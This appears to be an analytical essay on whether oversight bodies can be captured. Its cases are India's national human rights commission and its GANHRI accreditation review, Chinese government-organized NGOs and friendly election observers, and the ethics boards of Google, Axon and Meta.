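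These complaints all concern how the commission is set up. The evidence about its results comes mostly from its critics. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch in December 2025, eleven organizations said that the commission had inherited more than 700 cases when the government dissolved Jammu and Kashmir's human rights bodies in 2019, and had investigated four of them. They also said that it rarely went beyond recommending compensation and had never recommended a prosecution. A heavy workload might explain the small number of investigations, but probably not the lack of stronger recommendations.

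India's chief justice, Surya Kant, takes a much kinder view of the commission. In October 2026 he called it a trusted address for the aggrieved and said such a body gets its influence from credibility earned over time, not from coercive force (Business Standard, *NHRC has grown into trusted address for aggrieved, says CJI Surya Kant*, 2026).

### The challenge and the postponed decision

The committee deferred India's renewal in 2016, but the commission kept its A at the following year's review. The committee deferred renewal again in 2023 and a third time in 2024, when it noted that most of its recommendations, many of them repeated, remained unaddressed (Amnesty International, 2024). In March 2025 it recommended a downgrade.

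The commission challenged the recommendation with the support of the institutions of Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe. A challenge needs at least four supporters from two regions, so without any one of them the recommendation would have stood without a debate. The Bureau rejected the challenge in December 2025, leaving the final decision to the committee. The committee was due to decide in spring 2026, when the one-year notice ended, but GANHRI postponed the review to November.

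Press reports have often treated the downgrade as complete. The Leaflet's *As India's NHRC gets a downgraded 'B' status* described the commission as officially downgraded in April 2025, although ThePrint correctly reported that nothing would take effect before 2026. In a lecture on December 4, 2026, Bhuyan said that GANHRI had accepted the recommendation, but he may have meant the Bureau's decision a year earlier. No result of the November session was public by December 5, which is normal because GANHRI publishes the committee's report only after institutions have had 28 days to challenge it.

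Before that session, a group of NGOs and individuals sent the committee an assessment of the commission's reforms, published as Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026). They acknowledged that the commission had taken up more cases on its own initiative and publicized its work better, but they considered these improvements cosmetic. The commission calls its Investigation Division "multidimensional", yet the division still consisted entirely of police officers. The redesigned website showed how many complaints had been received and closed, but no longer gave the numbers of deaths in custody and alleged extrajudicial killings. This omission is the most revealing detail, because those are cases in which the commission has to check the police.

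Ramasubramanian has also used the word "cosmetic", but about the Paris Principles. According to a letter from ten organizations that Human Rights Watch published in March 2026, he said that the principles focus on formal structures and public statements at the expense of substance, and suggested overhauling them and replacing GANHRI as the accrediting body. He is partly right, because the statistical studies found only a modest link between formal safeguards and effectiveness. But the dispute over police investigators is about who does the work, which is a matter of substance. He also made his proposal while GANHRI was examining his own commission.

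In June 2026 the commission's chief joined the first meeting of human rights bodies from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia, Iran and Belarus. He told them cooperation should respect sovereignty and non-interference in internal affairs, according to IANS's *NHRC chief attends meeting of SCO member states* (2026). The accreditation committee had recommended in 2023 that Russia's institution lose its accreditation. A network like this might eventually offer its members friendlier recognition, though there is no sign yet that it plans to grade them.

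### Iraq and Nepal

Iraq's High Commission for Human Rights has a more obvious problem, because the minister of justice heads it. GANHRI notes that it has no board of commissioners and that it published its annual reports for 2021 to 2023 with the minister's approval. Still, the commission reported that its monitoring had led to cameras in the interrogation areas of places of detention. In October 2025 the committee recommended a B after a special review, according to MENA Rights Group's *Iraq's National Human Rights Institution downgraded over ineffectiveness concerns* (2025). The same organization's *Iraq must translate human rights commitments made during Universal Periodic Review* dates a first recommendation to October 2024, so the 2025 session probably came at the end of the one-year notice. India's notice had run for 20 months by November 2026.

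Nepal's commission also faced a downgrade, after a dispute over how the government had appointed its members, but the committee renewed its A grade in October 2023. Under GANHRI's rules, an institution facing a downgrade keeps its grade if it supplies written evidence that it still conforms to the Paris Principles. It can do this by fixing the problem or by persuading the committee that the problem is less serious than it looked. Because either is enough, Nepal's A alone is weak evidence of reform.

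### What the grades achieve

The threat of a lower grade does seem to prompt institutions to act. People's Watch, an Indian rights group critical of the commission, credits the committee's scrutiny with the commission's first attempt since 1993 to overhaul itself. But the committee judged the steps India had taken by March 2025 "either insufficient or not yet implemented".

Australia went further. In 2022 its parliament passed a law requiring the posts of president and member of its human rights commission to be publicly advertised and filled on merit. The committee accepted that the law, together with a new appointments policy, settled its earlier concerns. India's commission says such a reform would drive away good candidates. Australia's commission had lobbied for the change, so the committee was not solely responsible for it.

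India's parliament amended the commission's founding law in 2019 without making the changes the committee wanted. One reason may be that a downgrade penalizes the commission, which would lose its vote and its voice in Geneva, when only the government and parliament can change the law. A government that finds its commission useful as an international credential has some reason to avoid a downgrade, but one that would prefer a quieter commission may not mind a B rating.

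The procedure is also slow. Fourteen years passed between the first concerns about India and a recommended downgrade, and the commission kept its A grade throughout. Each delay can be justified as a fair chance to improve, but together they make the A grade a poor guide to an institution's current conduct.

### Whether the graders can be captured

A network whose members grade one another could be captured through mutual leniency. Every institution on the committee or the Bureau also comes up for review, so it has a reason to be lenient with others in the hope of the same treatment. A captured institution that keeps its A grade can still vote and run for office. The Wire described India as an influential Bureau member with bargaining chips.

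A less obvious risk resembles cultural capture. The heads of human rights institutions know from experience how little they can do about a hostile parliament or an empty post, so they are likely to sympathize with colleagues in the same position. The Bureau's advice on Argentina may partly reflect this sympathy.

The record so far does not show capture. The committee has recommended removing Russia and Myanmar, and it opened a special review of Great Britain's commission. The Bureau rejected a challenge from one of its own members, the commission of India, the world's most populous country. UN staff, who are not graded themselves, prepare the files, and NGOs can add unwelcome evidence to them. The four institutions that supported India may have thought the committee was wrong. Bureau members must give written reasons for supporting a challenge, and outsiders could judge their motives better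 if GANHRI published those reasons.

Delay is harder to defend because it always benefits the institution under review. If the committee renews India's A rating while seconded police officers still carry out the commission's investigations, that would be the best evidence yet that a large member can wait out the committee's objections.

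## Chinese government-organized NGOs at the United Nations, and friendly election observers

A human rights commission is openly a state body, even when its statute makes it independent. Non-governmental organizations (NGOs) are supposed to be independent of the state, and UN human rights bodies rely on them for facts that governments would rather leave out. A government may therefore gain more from a friendly NGO than from a friendly commission, as long as listeners don't notice that the government is behind the NGO.

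A GONGO (government-organized non-governmental organization) looks like part of civil society, but a government set it up, leads it or directs it. It is the state's equivalent of a corporate front group. Viana David (2025), in *China's Efforts to Block Civil Society Access to the United Nations*, proposes two criteria for identifying one: a state effectively controls the group, for example through its funding, management or legal status, and the group consistently promotes that state's positions without ever criticizing it. Neither criterion is enough alone, since some independent charities depend on government grants and some independent groups sincerely agree with their government.

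Viana David works for ISHR, the Geneva NGO, which trains activists to use the UN and has had its own disputes with Chinese groups, so he is a party to this conflict as well as a researcher. He writes about Chinese groups, but he also lists India, Pakistan, Cuba, Sri Lanka, Iran and Israel among the countries whose GONGOs attend the Human Rights Council.

### How an NGO gets into the UN

Consultative status is UN accreditation that lets an NGO enter UN buildings, speak at the Human Rights Council and hold events there, but not vote. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) grants it under a 1996 resolution. An applicant needs aims that fit the UN Charter, a democratically adopted constitution and a way of holding its leaders to account, and it must disclose its funding sources. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the application form also includes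 a question about whether government officials sit on the board.

UN staff first check each NGO's application for consultative status. The Committee on NGOs, whose 19 member states ECOSOC elects for four years, then reviews it and makes a recommendation, which ECOSOC usually follows. If a member state asks the applicant a question during the session, the committee automatically postpones the application. So states decide which of their critics get consultative status, and any one of the 19 can delay a critic's application.

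### Counting the Chinese groups

In April 2025 ICIJ and 42 media partners published an investigation of the 106 accredited NGOs from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. They judged 59 to be GONGOs. As ICIJ's *Inside China Targets* explains, a group had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- the Chinese government supplied most of its funding (10 groups);
- a current government or party official held a leading post in it (46 groups);
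- it made pro-China statements at the UN.

Of the 59 groups on the list, 28 met more than one condition and 31 met only one. Funding and leadership can account for at most 56, so at least three groups are listed only because of what they said. Such statements are weak evidence of control, and using them as a condition makes it partly true by definition that GONGOs praise China.

Another ICIJ finding avoids this problem. Reporters read hundreds of statements that Chinese NGOs of every kind made at the Council from 2018 to 2024, and not one criticized China. Fear might explain some of this as well as control, since an independent group with staff in China has good reason not to criticize the government publicly. In 2013 Chinese authorities detained the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing's airport as she was leaving for a training course in Geneva, and she died in custody six months later.

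The number of groups counted as GONGOs depends heavily on the test used. Every Chinese NGO has to register with a ministry and accept supervision by a government department or the party, and ICIJ did not count that as control. It found that 53 of the 106 publicly pledge loyalty to the Communist Party and that 12 let the party intervene in decisions such as approving large donations or choosing leaders. Viana David considers nearly all 106 to be GONGOs, because he also counts former officials in leading posts and party branches written into a group's statutes as signs of control. The two studies are also not independent, since ICIJ took its data on speeches from ISHR.

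The clearest case is the China Society for Human Rights Studies, which has had consultative status since 1998. It appeared on the Council's speaking lists over 300 times between 2018 and 2024, more than any other Chinese NGO. Its president once chaired the government of Tibet, and its vice-president was a deputy director of the party's propaganda department. President Xi Jinping has called for giving the society "full play" in building China's influence. A representative told ICIJ that the society is "simply an academic institution."

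Some groups do little to hide who directs them. Under its constitution, the China Foundation for Human Rights Development answers to the propaganda department and upholds the party's leadership. The UN gave it consultative status in 2020 even though, unlike Peru's ombudsman, it lacked even formal independence.

### Praise, speaking time and surveillance

Chinese GONGOs signed up to speak at the Council 13 times in 2018 and 289 times in 2024, by Viana David's count. The number of statements they delivered rose from 5 to 82. Part of the increase came from the Council accepting video statements during the pandemic, so speakers no longer had to fly to Geneva. The government also helped. In 2020 the foreign ministry said that it had "vigorously supported and guided" Chinese NGOs to go to the UN, and local governments have since run seminars and online tutorials on how to apply for status.

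Averaged over a whole year, the groups take up little of the Council's time. They matter more on a few occasions that China cares about:

| Occasion | Share from Chinese GONGOs |
|---|---|
| All NGO statements at the Council, 2018 | about 1 in 500 |
| All NGO statements at the Council, 2024 | about 1 in 25 |
| Debate on toxic substances, September 2023, where they attacked Japan's release of water from Fukushima | 30% |
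| Panel on the right to development, September 2024 | 30% |
| Written reports for the UN women's rights committee's review of China, 2023 | 41 of 82 |
| Adoption of China's periodic review, March 2019 | 6 of 10 speaking slots |
| Adoption of China's periodic review, June 2024 | 5 of 10 speaking slots |

The last two rows show the crowding most clearly. The Council had room for ten NGOs at the 2024 session, and 26 Chinese GONGOs signed up. One woman, speaking for both the Beijing Crafts Council and the China Ethnic Minority Association, praised China's support for ethnic handicrafts and then complained of people who "smear our efforts". Whether or not anyone believed them, speeches like this took slots that Uyghur or Tibetan groups could then not use.

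The groups failed to stop the UN's 2022 report on Xinjiang, the region where China had detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Nearly 1,000 organizations, including 20 Chinese NGOs with consultative status, signed an open letter urging Michelle Bachelet, the UN high commissioner for human rights, not to publish it. She published it minutes before leaving office, and it concluded that China's actions might amount to crimes against humanity. The Council then voted, by a margin of two, against holding a debate on the report. Xi's calls to several heads of state before the vote probably helped China more than any NGO's statement.

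The groups also watch China's critics. Fifteen activists and lawyers told ICIJ and its partners that they had been surveilled or harassed by people they believed were working for the Chinese government. When the Council reviewed China in January 2024, Tibetan activists reported that people with NGO badges photographed them in the line outside. Sophie Richardson, a former China director of Human Rights Watch, said a man had photographed her laptop screen and then her face. Most activists who came to Geneva for the review could not get into the room because GONGO delegates had taken most of the NGO seats.

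In March 2024 ISHR arranged a confidential meeting at its office between activists and Bachelet's successor, Volker Türk. Shortly before it began, four people who said they were from the "Guangdong Human Rights Association" came to the door and asked to take part. Two activists then reported that someone in a black van had photographed them in the street. ISHR identified one of the visitors as a party official at a Guangzhou university who had spoken at the Council days earlier on behalf of the China Society for Human Rights Studies. The official told ICIJ that they could not remember the visit clearly.

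The UN left this incident out of its yearly report on reprisals against people who cooperate with it because the information did not fully meet its criteria. The caution is understandable, since the identification rests on ISHR's word and photographs. But the incident affects activists whether or not the identification is proven. The UN human rights office says that fewer Chinese human rights defenders now take part in its work than ever before. GONGOs are one possible reason, along with Cao's death and Hong Kong's 2020 national security law.

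### The committee that decides who gets in

China has sat on the Committee on NGOs continuously since 2006. From 2020 to 2024 it asked applicants 747 questions and caused 566 postponements, 19% of the total, according to Viana David. Its share reached 27% in 2024. Most of the questions sounded routine and concerned an applicant's activities or money. Others were about wording. China held up 70 applications over references to Taiwan, including one from a Peruvian organization for Indigenous women that had posted an article calling Taiwan a country. It delayed an application from Colombia's association of psychologists for similar reasons.

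No organization devoted to the rights of Uyghurs has consultative status. Applications can also fail before they reach the committee. When the World Uyghur Congress applied in 2019, UN staff turned it down, saying that it promoted an independent state on Chinese territory.

The United States uses the same tactic, and asked China-based applicants 78 questions between 2020 and 2024. Britain asked several applicants how they could be non-governmental while belonging to a ministry. In January 2025, China and the United States together asked 45% of the questions that led to postponements. China is therefore right that its own NGOs face questioning too. The results differ, however, since a quarter of the 106 China-based groups with status gained it in 2022 and 2023 alone.

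Once the committee postpones an application, it is much less likely to approve it. At its last session in 2026 it approved 71 of 102 new applications but only 19 of the 361 it had postponed earlier (5.2%), according to ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session*. Some of those applicants may have had real problems, and others had stopped answering. But two of the groups whose files the committee closed that session had replied to its questions for more than eight years before giving up. China, Pakistan and India asked over half the questions.

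Other governments also use this method. CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee* reports that Algeria got two groups shut out of the UN in January 2026. ECOSOC can overrule the NGO committee, and in two votes that the United States proposed, it admitted 16 organizations that had waited at least six years. One of them, a network for the rights of Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, had waited more than 15 years.

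The next committee is unlikely to be more welcoming. In April 2026 ECOSOC filled the 19 seats for 2027 to 2030 from only 20 candidates, according to ISHR's *Uncompetitive election lands 13 States with troubled relationship with civil society*. Democracy Without Borders notes that Freedom House rates five of the 19 countries as free. China, India and Cuba keep their seats, and Peru gains one.

### China's answer and the UN's objection

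A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington did not directly answer ICIJ's questions about the NGOs and wrote instead that China had contributed "constructively to global human rights governance". China has told the committee that it always supports NGO participation that follows the rules.

A working paper that China's diplomatic allies circulated in February 2024 contains a more serious reply. In it, twelve governments from a group to which China belongs asked whose interests NGOs in poorer countries serve if they depend on money from rich ones, and called for ways to hold NGOs accountable for abusing their UN status. Western governments do fund many human rights groups, and a funder can shape a group's priorities without giving orders. But the comparison fails because Western NGOs regularly denounce Western governments at the Council, whereas the Chinese groups never criticized Beijing.

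The UN human rights office told ICIJ that it could not start separating "authentic" from "non-authentic" NGOs, because the distinction would be unworkable and open to abuse. Both objections have some force. Reasonable tests already produce anything from 12 Chinese GONGOs to nearly 106, and someone would have to apply whichever test the UN chose. The obvious candidate is the Committee on NGOs, where China could use a rule against sham organizations to exclude exiled Uyghurs as agents of Washington. (Money probably does not explain the office's caution. China's donations to it had grown to $4 million by 2023, but the United States gave more than $36 million in 2024.)

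Viana David also rejects a blanket definition, for much the same reason. He prefers case-by-case assessment and better records of what GONGOs do. Disclosure would be simpler, because it doesn't require deciding which groups are authentic. Applicants already tell the UN about officials on their boards and money from governments, and the Council could display those answers beside each speaker's name. A group could lie on the form, but ICIJ's reporters found much of their evidence on public websites, sometimes on Chinese pages that differed from the English ones.

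### Whether friendly voices change minds

Two diplomats who spoke to Viana David anonymously doubted that the GONGOs persuade anyone in Geneva. One, from a Western country, said their statements were "not discreet, therefore not convincing". The other, from the Global South, found the GONGOs very easy to identify and warned against overstating their influence. Two diplomats willing to talk to a human rights NGO are a small and sympathetic sample. Better evidence comes from elections, where governments have used a similar tactic for longer and researchers have run experiments.

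Most governments now invite foreign observers to their elections, and a bad report can lead to protests or a loss of aid. Some governments therefore also invite observers they can rely on to approve. In Belarus in 2001, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) said the vote had not met international standards. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, called it free and open, and state media gave them more coverage than the OSCE observers. The political scientists Sarah Bush, Christina Cottiero and Lauren Prather call such missions "zombie" monitors. *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026) reports that by 2020 they were observing about as many elections as the serious missions were.

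Maria Debre and Lee Morgenbesser argued in 2017 that autocrats use these missions mainly to convince their own citizens that an election was sound. In *Competing Verdicts* (2023), Morrison, Savun and colleagues cited that argument and tested whether friendly observers reduce unrest. They studied 328 elections that had foreign observers and took place between 1990 and 2012 in countries that were not liberal democracies. They used news reports to record each mission's verdict and to count protests, clashes and similar events from the third to the thirtieth day after the vote.

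For a typical election with two missions, their model predicts about 12 such events if both condemn it, and fewer than two if one condemns it and the other approves. Condemnation by at least one mission multiplies the expected number of events by about six, but approval by another mission divides that number by nearly ten. The model therefore predicts roughly as little unrest after a split verdict as after no condemnation at all.

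Governments choose their observers, and one that can summon friendly missions may also be better at preventing protest. Morrison and colleagues controlled for election quality and, in a further check, for censorship and repression. When they also controlled for lasting differences between countries, the estimated reduction in unrest from an approving mission fell from about tenfold to about fivefold. The effect is still large, but the method cannot rule out that a government invited friendly observers and tightened control at the same time. The absence of protest is also weak evidence that people believed the observers, since they may stay home because they expect protest to fail.

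To look at belief directly, Morrison and colleagues surveyed 583 people in Turkey, recruited through Facebook in December 2022. Respondents read about a future presidential election that one side won by 1%. In one version, the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States both condemned the election. In the other, one of them, chosen at random, condemned it and the other approved it. People who read about a split verdict were significantly more likely to think the election free and fair, and significantly less likely to support protests. The two groups' views on threats and vandalism by the losing side did not clearly differ.

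This experiment shows that disagreement between observers matters, but it is weaker evidence about sham observers. In half of the versions where the observers disagreed, the OSCE, the more established mission, approved the election. The comparison group also read two condemnations while the others read one, so having one fewer critic could explain part of the effect. Only 14% of the sample supported the ruling party, so the result mostly describes people inclined to distrust the government.

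EGAP's *Election Observers and Perceptions of Electoral Credibility* describes large, nationally representative surveys in Tunisia that randomly varied which observers people heard about and, separately, whether the verdict was good or bad. According to Morrison and colleagues, most people in Bush and Prather's Tunisian survey found the Arab League's observers more trustworthy and credible than European ones, although the League's members are autocracies. Local people may therefore trust an observer that experts regard as a sham. But in their later book, *Monitors' Effects* (2022), Bush and Prather found that merely telling people that international observers were present did not raise trust in any of the countries they studied. In Tunisia, positive reports did raise trust compared with negative ones.

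Özkaraca and Pratt come closest to testing the tactic of citing friendly observers. Early in 2026 they surveyed about 1,000 English-speaking Kenyans online, matched to the population by age and gender, about an imaginary disputed election in 2032. A critical report from the African Union or the European Union lowered people's rating of the election by about two points on a ten-point scale, from an average of 5.1. Some respondents then read that the government had rejected the report and pointed to approval from the East African Community, a regional body that researchers class as a low-quality observer. On average this made no difference, because strong supporters of the winner thought better of the election and opponents thought worse of it.

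The Kenyan and Turkish experiments tested different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Both Kenyan groups read one critical report, and one group also read the friendly verdict and the government's rebuttal. The friendly verdict reached Kenyans through the government, which had an obvious interest in it, while the Turkish text presented both missions neutrally. Friendly observers probably help a government more when the news reports their verdict as one opinion among several than when the president quotes it.

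Özkaraca and Pratt also tested 205 current and former US foreign policy officials, recruited through LinkedIn, in a simulated National Security Council meeting about the same Kenyan election. The officials rated their confidence in the election from 0 to 100. A critical report cut that confidence by about 25 points, and the friendly observers' approval restored roughly 8 of them. If the approval had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Only about 2% of invited officials took part.

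The government could also accuse the critics of misunderstanding the country and relying on biased sources. These accusations restored about as much confidence among the American officials, but made them less willing to continue aid to Kenya. Citing friendly observers did not have that effect, and it made officials more likely to mention uncertainty when explaining their decision. Among Kenyans, the accusations slightly increased willingness to protest.

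If the American result holds up, friendly observers have the most influence on people who make decisions from a distance and worry about acting on disputed facts. The same may be true of GONGOs. A diplomat who sits through the Council's sessions soon learns which speakers to ignore, but an official in a distant capital may only read that NGOs disagreed about Xinjiang.

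## Company ethics boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Several technology companies have set up ethics boards to review how their products or policies affect people. The company writes the board's mandate, picks its first members, decides what they see and usually pays for everything. Google closed its council in 2019 after a staff protest. Most of the board at Axon, which supplies police forces, resigned in 2022. The Oversight Board at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is still operating and still disagrees with the company.

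| | Google's council | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | About a dozen | 21 |
| Who chose the first ones | Google | Axon's directors | Meta, then Meta with the first co-chairs |
| Workload | Four meetings a year | Two formal meetings a year, plus calls | Part-time, all year |
| Pay | None | $5,000 a year and $5,000 per meeting | Reportedly six figures |
| What the company owed it | Nothing | Consultation, by its own promise | Obedience on single posts, a reply on everything else |

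### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. The council would advise on hard cases, such as facial recognition, under the AI principles Google had published the year before. Its members included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state.

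Two other appointments drew objections. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google employees had protested only a year earlier against Google's drone work for the Pentagon. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her public statements about transgender people and immigrants. Acquisti withdrew. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council and said it would start over.

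The council never met, so nobody knows how Google would have treated its advice, but its design was not promising. The members were outside volunteers who would have seen only what Google chose to bring them, and Biddle and colleagues note that development teams were free to ignore their recommendations. The protest was about who sat on the council, so with eight uncontroversial members it would probably have survived and been just as weak. Employees, whom the company could not easily replace, had more influence over Google than the council would have had.

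### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and many of the body cameras that police wear. Its AI ethics board, which began work in 2018, was a more serious effort. The members included AI researchers, lawyers, community advocates and people with police experience. The Policing Project at New York University's law school did the research and drafted the reports, so Axon did not control the text. The board also saw some products during development. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. The board had real influence on that decision, although the technology was unreliable at the time and Axon may have had doubts of its own.

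In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board considered a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, but only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members voted 8 to 4 against it. They knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what limits a trial would need.

On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan, to station Taser drones in schools and link them to live cameras. The board had not reviewed this version, and members had asked the company to hold back. Nine of them resigned within days, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. Axon paused the project, but the resignations probably explain only part of that decision, since many others also criticized the plan that week.

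Axon later set up a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, the kind of product the old board had opposed. Face recognition had improved since 2019, which is a fair reason to reopen the question. Barry Friedman, a law professor and former board member, complained that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting, though nothing from 2019 required the company to seek either.

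### What Meta's board can see and decide

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the company's failure to control hate speech in Myanmar. Until then, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had final authority over every post. The Board took its first cases in October 2020. It now recruits its own members, as a founding member explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Members serve three-year terms, which they can renew twice.

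A case begins when a user who has lost an appeal at Meta takes it to the Board, or when Meta refers a difficult post itself. The Board questions Meta, invites public comments and decides whether the post stays up. Under the charter, Meta must carry out that ruling unless doing so would break the law. Meta has to treat identical posts the same way only where this is technically and operationally feasible. On Meta's general rules and systems, the Board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days and may reject.

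In a 2023 case from Cambodia, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence, and Meta removed the video. The Board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, but Meta declined. A suspension would have meant a much bigger quarrel with the government.

The Oversight Board depends on Meta's answers for information. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its five-year report from December 2025, concedes that the Board "never gets as much access or influence as it would like." The clearest example is cross-check, a program that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. The public learned about it from a whistleblower in 2021. Once the Board knew what to ask, Meta disclosed a good deal and admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape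 enforcement. The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta later reported that it was settling most cross-check reviews 96% faster.

### The record in numbers

By December 2025 the Board had published more than 200 decisions, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. That is about 40 a year, while in February 2024 alone Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. The Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza told Platformer that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that single rulings mean much in themselves. They matter as a way to address Meta's general rules, so what happens to the Board's recommendations is a better measure of its influence.

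The Oversight Board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of its recommendations. That figure is probably too high, because the 74% in the Board's previous annual report, described in *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, included recommendations still in progress and ones that Meta said it was already following. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. In the appendix, Meta lists the current status of 89 of them: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and 2 with no further updates planned. Meta presumably finished many of the others earlier, so 21 out of 89 would understate the share it has completed.

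Meta can carry out a recommendation without fully resolving the Board's concern. In 2023 the Board asked Meta to develop a way of measuring its work during elections and to publish the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had created a framework, which the Board welcomed. But in October 2026 the Board complained that Meta still had no public metrics showing how well its enforcement worked (Oversight Board, 2026).

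Other recommendations clearly changed Meta's practices. Meta now tells users which rule a removed post broke. After Meta stopped treating the slogan "death to Khamenei" as a threat during Iran's protests, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the pages and accounts compared in the Board's report. Events in Iran could account for some of that increase, but the old rule had plainly suppressed political speech.

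In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), Stanford law professor Douek credits the Board with meaningful independence and with reforms that activists had sought for years, but makes three criticisms. The Board cites human rights law without explaining what view of free speech lies behind its rulings. It counts how many recommendations Meta adopts instead of asking whether users are better off. It also avoids the hardest questions. In 2021, for example, Meta asked whether it should ban Donald Trump permanently after the Capitol riot, and the Board upheld the suspension but told Meta to decide on the permanent penalty itself.

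The Trump ruling is more defensible than its critics allow. Meta had suspended Trump indefinitely, a penalty not in its rules, and then asked the Board to decide what should happen. The Board sent the question back because the choice belonged to the company. A body meant only to lend legitimacy would have had good reason to make that choice itself and take responsibility for it.

In 2018 many critics thought Meta's Oversight Board would be a sham. Within a few years newspapers reported its decisions as they would a court's, and legal databases filed them beside judicial opinions. Douek argues that the Board earned this standing largely through its procedures, while falling short on the work it was set up to do. The Board regularly overturns Meta's decisions, but this is weaker evidence against capture than it would normally be. Restoring one post barely affects Meta, and a company could happily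 accept many small defeats if they made outsiders trust the Board on larger matters where it can only advise.

### January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech, including speech about transgender people and immigrants. These were among the biggest changes to its moderation since the Board began, and the announcement surprised the Board. The Board first responded by welcoming the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking, in a statement that Platformer called "bizarrely upbeat."

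The Board was tougher in April 2025, when it ruled on cases affected by the new rules. It criticized Meta for making the changes hastily and for not saying whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. But a divided Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up two posts about transgender people. Meta must obey the Board's ruling on a post, but the charter gives the Board no say in when or how Meta rewrites its policies, so Meta can change the rule the next day.

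Later in 2025, reporters and whistleblowers alleged that Meta's rules had let its chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children, and that the company expected to earn $16 billion in a year from scams and ads for banned goods. Meta disputes much of this. The Board made no public statement about the allegations. Carozza agreed that there was "a lot more room for the board to speak more generally" and blamed its habit of acting like a court and waiting for cases.

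By October 2026 the Board's co-chairs had begun to criticize Meta publicly without waiting for a case. They objected to its removal of activist accounts during the "No Kings" protests in the United States and to its restrictions on the ad accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, around an election. This is good evidence of independence, though both were enforcement mistakes, and it is easier for a company to admit a mistake than to admit that a deliberate policy was wrong.

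### Who pays for the Board

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust whose trustees it appointed. The trust funds the company that employs the Board's staff and contracts with its members. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and pledged another $150 million in 2022. The Board said at the time that Meta cannot take the money back and that the trust can spend it only on the Board. For 2025 to 2027, Meta promised at least $35 million a year, according to InnovationAus, but *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) gives the figure as $30 million.

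The Board hoped that other platforms would hire it and share the cost, but none has, and Meta is still the trust's only contributor. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget significantly that year, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases. Eight weeks later Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that extra money would fund the Board through 2028. Neither side disclosed the amount.

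The Board defends its independence on the grounds that it has its own leadership, its members have fixed terms, and Meta cannot withdraw committed funds because it dislikes a decision. The founding member who wrote for Just Security says that reliance on one contributor has not compromised the Board, and mentions having publicly denounced Meta's retreat from moderation. In the same essay, the member calls the dependence a vulnerability and proposes a fund that the whole industry would pay into.

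Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the Board's creation, told Platformer that the funding "limits their willingness to push back," because for many members the job is "a very nice paycheck." An irrevocable trust protects the Board from punishment for past decisions, but it offers much less protection at the next renewal, when Meta decides how much to add. Members who want the Board to survive therefore have a reason for caution beyond their own pay. Klonick still gave the Board a C and thought the experiment worth doing. Before it existed, activists abroad who wanted a post restored had to know someone at Facebook.

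### Does the board have power?

For Biddle and colleagues, an ethics office is more than symbolic if it has power, meaning that it can make other units do what they otherwise would not. They borrow three conditions for this from a theory of how departments gain power over one another, and an office needs all of them to at least some degree:

- It helps the organization cope with uncertainty, for example about how users or regulators will react to a product.
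- Others cannot easily replace it, because it has expertise that the organization lacks elsewhere.
- It is central. Its work connects with the work of many other units, and if it stopped, the organization's main business would quickly suffer.

Outside investigators can look for signs of this by asking whether projects need the ethics office's approval, whether the office has ever refused it, and whether other units follow its requirements. A company that advertises its ethics office should answer in good faith, and Biddle and colleagues treat silence as a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not as proof.

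Google's council met none of the conditions, and closing it did not disrupt Google's operations. Axon's board did better on the first condition. It helped the company judge how the public would react to face recognition, and Axon took its advice. But Axon could replace the board with another council, and product development continued without it. The members could put the most pressure on Axon by resigning publicly, which they could do only once.

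Meta's Board is harder to judge. It has ruled against the company many times, and Meta complies on the posts concerned, so the Board constrains other units. Its members also know about politics and speech in countries that staff at Meta's headquarters may understand poorly. But it scores close to zero on centrality, because Meta would go on moderating billions of posts much as before if the Board closed tomorrow. The reported talk of ending its funding suggests that some managers agree. The Board therefore barely passes, and mainly on small decisions.

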